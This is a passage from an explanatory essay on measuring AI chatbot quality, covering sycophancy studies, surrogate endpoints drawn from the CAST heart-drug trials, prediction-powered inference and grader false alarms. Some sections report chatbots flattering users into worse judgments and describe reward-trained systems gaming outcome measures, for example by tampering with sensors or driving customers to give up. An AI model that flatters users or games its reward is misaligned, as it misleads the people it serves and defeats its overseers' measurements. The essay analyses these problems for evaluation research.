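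The next major model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's measurements. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026) reports that the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI still had an incentive to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

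### How flattering answers affect people

Experiments since then have tested whether people rate a chatbot highly even when its flattery harms their judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 2,405 people. In one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives, and it either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received affirmation rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated the replies about 9% better and themselves 13% more likely to return to the chatbot.

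Nobody could check who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologize. The other two experiments used imagined disputes in which readers of an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference could come from the disapproval instead of the flattery.

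A task with a right answer avoids the question of who was at fault. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, which required numbers to be even. Of those who saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among people who used an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot tended to give examples that supported what the person already believed.

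A correct answer can also get a bad rating. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), one novice proposed a mistaken theory about a machine-learning task, and the less sycophantic of two chatbots disagreed. The novice kept the theory and gave that chatbot a low rating for reliability. Overall, participants rated the two chatbots equally high on helpfulness and reliability, although the more sycophantic one misled people.

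Flattery does not always make decisions worse, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

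These findings are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism. A flattering adviser who knows something useful can be better than no adviser but worse than a candid one.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that extra flattery did not improve ratings of an ordinary model, but that people rated the model as less respectful and less satisfying when it was instructed to put accuracy first. When simulated users pressed it to change its answers, the accuracy-first version was correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one. Users seem to like roughly the amount of flattery that current models provide, so ratings may not push developers to add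 more, but they do discourage developers from reducing it.

### The heart drugs that increased deaths

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

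The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?* describes how it assigned patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. Only patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug in a first phase entered the comparison, so each of them was a success by the surrogate measure. The investigators' 1991 report on encainide and flecainide gave these results after an average of ten months:

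| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes the same pattern in a smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients still available in the drug group had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 in the placebo group. But 9 of the original 48 drug patients had died, and only 1 of the 47 on placebo. Researchers could record heartbeats only in patients who were alive and still in the study. Satisfaction scores for a chatbot similarly leave out the people it serves worst if they stop using it.

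### Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the outcome in a trial. *Informed decision‐making* gives his definition in terms of death rates over time. In a simpler form, the main condition is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received must not improve that prediction. If extra heartbeats had met both requirements, with fewer extra beats meaning a lower risk of death, the patients on the drugs should have died less often. They died more often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

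For a chatbot, the treatment is the new version, the surrogate is a thumbs-up, and the outcome is whether the advice helped. Suppose a company followed up 1,000 replies from each version and found this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 700, of which 560 helped (80%) | 800, of which 520 helped (65%) |
| Thumbs-down | 300, of which 60 helped (20%) | 200, of which 40 helped (20%) |
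| All replies | 620 helped | 560 helped |

If Prentice's condition held, a reply with a thumbs-up would have an 80% chance of having helped, whichever version wrote it, and the new version would have helped in 680 cases. It helped in only 560, because users gave some of the thumbs-up for flattery. Within each version, replies with a thumbs-up were still much more likely to have helped than replies without one. A company that checked only whether a thumbs-up predicts helpfulness would wrongly conclude that it could use thumbs-up to compare versions.

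A surrogate can also be valid for one use and not for another. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* notes that the trial's results do not extend to irregular heartbeats that begin above the ventricles, for which flecainide has a good safety record in suitable patients. Likewise, clicks may be a good guide to the quality of spreadsheet formulas, which users can test at once, but a poor guide to the quality of advice about a quarrel. Willison quotes Anthropic's report that its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of a sample of Claude's conversations about personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

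Prentice's condition is harder to meet in AI training than in drug trials, because a drug stays fixed while it is tested, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to raise the reward. Training can therefore over-optimize for clicks, just as it can for a model grader's scores.

### The argument against training on outcomes

A developer could respond by rewarding good steps instead of looking for a better outcome to reward. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay for the research organization Ought, argues for this approach. If someone asks whether to take iron supplements, for example, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, discard those without a randomized trial or with a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest. A supervisor can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Similarly, engineers expected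 the James Webb Space Telescope to work before its launch because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for their position. First, systems can game outcome measures. If tampering with a sensor raises the score more easily than doing the work, a capable enough system trained on that score will eventually tamper with the sensor. Second, some outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over several decades, arrive too late or cost too much to collect. Training on outcomes therefore improves AI fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people engaged, and slowest at long-term planning.

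They count users' ratings as outcomes, so the GPT-4o update fits their first argument, although a thumbs-up records only an opinion. Actual outcomes are harder to game, but it is still possible. If a shop rewarded its chatbot whenever a customer did not write again, the chatbot could learn to make customers give up on getting help.

The main difficulty with their proposal is that someone has to approve the steps. A model trained for approval can learn to propose steps that only look sensible, so the method still depends on the quality of the grader. A later form of the idea, which *Thoughts on process based supervision* calls MONA, rewards each step by where an overseer expects it to lead, never by the eventual result. This removes the incentive to game the result, but the overseer can still be wrong.

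Approval works best where people can reliably judge a step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but cautioned that this might not hold outside mathematics. One reader of Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay argued that people's limited supervision time might be better spent specifying the desired outcome. Another predicted that developers would face strong pressure to optimize the whole system for results anyway.

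Each step of the reasoning behind the heart drugs looked sound, but acting on the conclusion killed patients. Philosophers often cite the case as evidence that trials are a better guide than reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that the philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees, arguing that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence. On either view, exposing the error required counting deaths.

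### Measuring with outcomes without training on them

A developer can use outcomes to check a system without training on them. OpenAI could have kept the clicks out of the reward and used them only in its A/B test. The clicks would still have favored flattering replies, but the model would not have been trained to earn them. Asking a sample of users a month later whether the advice had helped would have been a stronger check, provided their answers also stayed out of the reward.

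The separation is never complete, because developers use the measurements to choose which version to release. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful before its A/B test, and it released the one that did best with users. Picking one of five candidates optimizes for a measure much less than thousands of training updates do, but a company that repeats the choice with every release will gradually select for whatever the measure overrates.

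### Harms that nobody can wait for

The main outcome in the Kenyan trial, treatment failure, took two weeks to measure, and researchers could tolerate the failures they counted. Biological attacks could not be measured that quickly, and they would be intolerable. OpenAI cannot release a model and wait to see whether it leads to attacks, so it checks before release whether its most advanced models could contribute to severe harm from biological weapons or cyberattacks.

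A small trial cannot rule out rare disasters either. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So a million conversations without a disaster are compatible with a rate of 3 disasters per million. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 1,500 disasters a week.

Developers have to rely on judgment before release, supported by tests of whether the model can give dangerous instructions and whether its safeguards hold. These tests are surrogates too, and nobody can confirm that they meet Prentice's condition without observing the disasters they are meant to prevent. An expert's unease is weak evidence, but heeding it may only delay the release. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but a company that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download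 cannot take them back.

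## Estimating success from many model grades and a few outcomes

A company can't ask every user a month later whether its chatbot's advice helped, but it can ask a few hundred. Their answers alone give only a rough estimate of how often the chatbot succeeds. A model can grade every conversation, but its grades may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes using both. Evaluators grade everything with a model, obtain outcomes for a random sample, and subtract the grader's average error in that sample from the average grade. The method was meant for sciences where predictions are plentiful and measurements are scarce, such as the study of protein structures. Survey statisticians already knew the basic formula as the difference estimator.

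### Correcting the average grade

Suppose the online shop's chatbot has answered 10,000 customers, and a grader passes 80% of the replies. The shop picks 400 of these customers at random and finds out two weeks later whether their problems were solved:

| | Problem solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed the reply | 240 | 80 |
| Grader failed the reply | 8 | 72 |

The chatbot solved 248 of the 400 problems, or 62%. The grader wrongly passed 20% of the replies and wrongly failed 2%, so it overstated the sample's success rate by 18 points. Subtracting 18 points from the grader's 80% pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 62% for all 10,000.

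In symbols, let *f* be 1 if the grader passes a reply and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if the problem was solved and 0 if it wasn't. There are *n* = 400 replies with a known outcome and *N* = 9,600 without one. Then

estimate = average of *f* over the *N* replies − average of (*f* − *y*) over the *n* replies

variance = Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*f* − *y*)/*n*

Here Var(*f*) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Var(*f* − *y*) is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.188. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, or 2.2 percentage points. With the 400 outcomes alone, it would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or 2.4 points.

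The correction can also make an estimate less precise. If the grader's errors vary more than the outcomes do, the second term is larger than the variance from the outcomes alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the grades an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = average *y* in the sample + λ × (average *f* elsewhere − average *f* in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grades. The grades help correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the grader had passed 84% of the sample but only 80% of the other replies, the sample would probably contain too many good replies, and the estimate should come down.

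How far it should come down depends on what a pass is worth. In the table, 75% of passed replies solved the problem, compared with 10% of failed ones. An extra point of passes therefore implies about 0.65 extra points of success. The best weight is

λ = Cov(*y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*))

which gives 0.62, slightly below 0.65 because the number of other replies is limited.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Outcomes needed for the same precision |
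|---|---|---|---|
| Grades alone | 80% | 0.4 points | None, but the estimate is biased |
| 400 outcomes alone | 62% | 2.4 points | 400 |
| Corrected grades | 62% | 2.2 points | About 485 |
| Corrected grades with the best weight | 62% | 2.1 points | About 550 |

The first row has the smallest standard error and the worst estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 81%, and grading more replies would only narrow it around the wrong number. In comparisons between real models, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the grader was substantially biased, intervals based on raw grades never contained the true value, while intervals from *PPI++* and similar methods contained it about as often as they should.

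### Why a grader that is usually right saves so little work

The grader is correct on 78% of the replies in the sample, yet combining its grades with 400 outcomes gives an estimate only about as precise as 550 outcomes alone would. One reason is that a grader that passed every reply would be correct 62% of the time while adding no information. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.49 here.

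The other reason is that most verdicts provide little information about an individual reply. Before seeing the verdict, the shop would put the chance of success at 62%. A fail lowers this to 10%, but four fifths of the replies pass, and a pass raises it only to 75%.

The variance of the outcomes is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. Among replies with the same verdict, it averages 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.168. The verdicts therefore explain 29% of the variance, and this share equals the squared correlation ρ² between grades and outcomes. With unlimited free grades, *n* outcomes are worth at most

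*n* / (1 − ρ²)

which is about 560 in this case. Grading a million more replies would add only about ten to the 550.

Model grades can greatly reduce the number of outcomes needed only if the grader is very accurate. For 400 outcomes to give as precise an estimate with grades as 4,000 would without them, the correlation between grades and outcomes would have to be 0.95. If half the replies succeed and the grader makes both kinds of error equally often, the grader would have to be right 97% of the time. A panel of graders may not get much closer to that accuracy than a single grader because, as Kohli found, models tend to make the same mistakes.

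### The halving limit

The savings are smallest where companies would most like them, in testing a new model that is better than any available grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this situation a grader cannot reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each answer either succeeds or fails, and the grader passes or fails it.
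- The evaluators choose at random which answers get a gold label, and they use an estimate that is right on average.
- The grader agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model being tested succeeds.

Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding model grades can at most double the effective number of gold labels. This limit holds for any number of grades and any unbiased way of combining them with the labels.

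A sketch of the proof compares how well one can guess an answer's success with and without the grader. If the model's success rate is *b*, the best guess for each answer without a grader is *b*, and the average squared error is *b*(1 − *b*). With a grader, the best guess is *s*, the success rate among answers with the same verdict, and the squared error averages *s*(1 − *s*).

Now suppose someone turned each *s* into a yes-or-no prediction by saying "success" with probability *s*. The prediction would be wrong with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), exactly twice the squared error. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader agrees with the gold labels no more often than the model succeeds, these predictions must also be wrong at least as often as the model fails, which is 1 − *b*. The squared error with the grader is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2. As a share of the squared error without it, this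 is at least

((1 − *b*)/2) / (*b*(1 − *b*)) = 1/(2*b*)

Since *b* is at most 1, at least half of the variance remains, however the grader's errors are distributed.

Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader judges about 90% of them correctly, so the grader makes about as many errors as the model. If the grader misses 50 of the model's 100 failures and wrongly fails 50 good answers, only half of its fails are correct, and each gold label combined with the grades is as informative as 1.25 gold labels without them. If the grader catches every failure and all 100 of its errors are false alarms, each gold label is as informative as 1.8 without the grades.

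The theorem doesn't cover the shop's grader, because the grader is right 78% of the time and the chatbot succeeds only 62% of the time. A more general version covers graders that make fewer errors than the model. The grader makes 0.58 times as many errors as the chatbot, which raises the limit from 2 to 2/0.58, or about 3.5. The actual gain is only 1.4, so a high limit doesn't guarantee a large saving.

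Raw grades can even put strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader uses its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, so it disagrees with the key on 5 questions and scores 95%. A better model gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, so it disagrees on 10 and scores 90%.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how much model grades could reduce the number of labels needed on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Pass-or-fail grades reduced it by less than half in every case except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Grades given as probabilities reduced it further, but still by less than half when the grader judged a stronger model.

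The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with factoring 8,633. A weak model can then grade a strong one very well. Better sampling can also help.

### What breaks the correction

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors, on average, on replies with and without a known outcome. Random sampling ensures this. If a shop follows up only complaints, or only customers who fill in a survey, the assumption may not hold, and the standard error does not account for any resulting bias.

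Outcomes are often missing for the people a system served worst. Suppose the shop tries to reach a random sample, and every customer whose problem was solved replies but only half of the others do. Among those who reply, 77% had their problem solved. The grader overrates their conversations by only 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 70%. This is better than 77%, because the method accounts for the grader passing more of these conversations than usual. But it is still 8 points above the true 62%, and following up more customers in the same way would not reduce the gap. In Penda's 2025 study, about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call, so this kind of bias could easily be large.

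The grader must also be independent of the sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes. If the shop rewrites the grading instructions until the grades match the 400 outcomes, the grader will look more accurate on those replies than it is on the other 9,600, and the correction will be too small. The shop can avoid this by using one set of outcomes to improve the grader and another to calculate the correction.

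A correction can become out of date overnight when a grader changes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader change at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the company's factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to investigate before it could conclude that only the measurement had changed. Choosing another model has a similar effect. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of problems in 2,904 coding sessions, and some gave systematically harsher ratings than others.

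A changed product causes the same difficulty. Suppose the shop updates its chatbot and the grader's pass rate rises from 80% to 90%. If the grader still overrates replies by 18 points, the success rate is now 72%. But the shop could also assume that the grader still passes 97% of successful replies and 53% of unsuccessful ones, as it did in the sample. The success rate θ would then satisfy

0.90 = 0.97θ + 0.53(1 − θ)

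which gives about 85%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimates, and in one version lets them vary between groups of outputs. If the update only made the replies more convincing, however, the success rate could still be 62%. The old outcomes fit all three possibilities, so the shop needs new ones.

Training a chatbot against the grader makes the last possibility likely, because training rewards false passes as much as true ones. A random sample collected after training would still give a valid correction. But the grades would probably be less closely related to the outcomes, so the grader would save less work.

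### Reusing a calibrated grader

Calibrating a grader means converting its scores into the outcomes they usually correspond to. For the shop, a pass counts as a 75% chance of success and a fail as a 10% chance. Collecting new outcomes for every version of a chatbot is expensive, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes calibrating the grader once and checking whether the calibration still works. For each new version, period or group of users, evaluators collect a few gold labels and test whether the calibrated grades are right on average. If not, the evaluators recalibrate or decline to report a success rate.

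Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, answered by five versions of a chatbot. The calibration still worked for three versions that differed from the original in ordinary ways, such as a new prompt. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful. The calibrated grader overrated that version's answers, and the check detected this. With gold labels for 5% of the answers used in calibration, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost.

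This saving is consistent with the halving limit. It appears to be relative to labeling every answer from all five versions, which would give far more precision than most decisions need, and it relies on using one calibration for several versions. The gold labels also came from GPT-5, so the study shows that a cheap grader can predict an expensive grader's grades. The savings could be smaller with outcomes from users.

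### Choosing which replies to check

A random sample wastes some checks on replies that the grader almost always judges correctly. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to check more often where the grader is likely to be wrong without biasing the estimate. Each reply gets a known probability π of being checked, and the estimate is the average of

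*f* + (*y* − *f*)/π for checked replies, and *f* for the others

Dividing each of the grader's errors by π, the probability of checking that reply, makes the error also count for similar replies that nobody checked. The best π is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on the reply, capped at 1.

Suppose the grader is wrong about 4% of 9,000 routine replies and 36% of 1,000 replies about refunds. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so the shop should check refund replies three times as often. If it checks 3% of the routine replies and 9% of the refund replies, it makes 360 checks:

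| | Checks | Errors found, on average | Weight of each error | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine replies | 270 | 11 | 33 | 360 |
| Refund replies | 90 | 32 | 11 | 360 |

The variance is nearly a fifth lower than with 360 random checks. But every reply must have some chance of being checked. If the shop never checked routine replies, it would miss half of the grader's errors and could not tell from its data. The method also helps little when the grader's errors are spread evenly. To know where the grader tends to go wrong, the shop needs some outcomes first, or has to trust the grader's own confidence.

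The same work gives a formula for how many outcomes to collect. Suppose an outcome costs 100 times as much as a grade. For the shop's original grader, the recommended share of customers to follow up is 38%, which reduces the total cost of reaching a given precision by less than 2% compared with using outcomes alone. If the shop keeps the same grader but first calibrates its grades to 75% and 10%, the recommended share falls to 16% and the saving rises to 19%.

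### False alarms when failures are rare

Many companies use graders mainly to find bad replies that someone should look at. When bad replies are rare, most of the flagged ones are fine. If a share *r* of replies are bad, and the grader flags a share *t* of the bad ones and a share *a* of the good ones, then the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are bad, and the grader catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the good ones. It grades about 99% of all replies correctly, but only 9 of its roughly 109 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

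MagicSchool had this problem. Over six months, its graders made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined the reported failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, but with so much disagreement, analysts would probably spend most of their time on flags that required no action.

The company revised 21 graders, each of which looks for one kind of failure. It chose the best model for each grader. It rewrote many of the rubrics so that a reply fails only if the problem is unambiguous or affects most of the reply, and matching one item on a checklist is no longer enough to fail it. For most graders, it also required up to five runs of the same model to agree before raising a flag, which mainly removes flags caused by random variation.

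Rohlfs and colleagues compared the graders before and after these changes on 2,482 invented cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

A company could also reduce false alarms by having its graders flag almost nothing. To guard against this, MagicSchool wrote 570 further cases with severe, obvious failures, and the new graders caught all of them. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a similar safeguard, under which a change that reduces false alarms can go ahead only if the share of real problems caught stays within a set limit.

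MagicSchool's improvement in precision is too large to be an artifact of the comparison, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the graders may do worse on new cases. Reviewers checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules decided some of the 4,002 earlier ones, which may partly explain why the later graders appear to have found more real failures with far fewer flags. The severe cases are also weak evidence of how well the graders catch subtler failures, which a stricter rule is more likely to miss.

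Checking only the flagged replies cannot show how many failures a grader misses. In the invented example with 10 bad replies, the shop could check all 109 flagged replies and a random 400 of the other 9,891. It would probably find no failures among the 400, but up to about 0.75% of the unflagged replies, or 74, could still be bad, compared with the 9 it had found. A few hundred outcomes are enough to measure a success rate of 62% reasonably well, but too few to tell you much about failures that occur once in a thousand replies.

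MagicSchool's precision figures also measure only how often reviewers agreed that a flagged reply was bad. The conversations were invented and no student received the replies, so the figures cannot show whether the failures the graders now catch are the ones that harm students' learning or safety.
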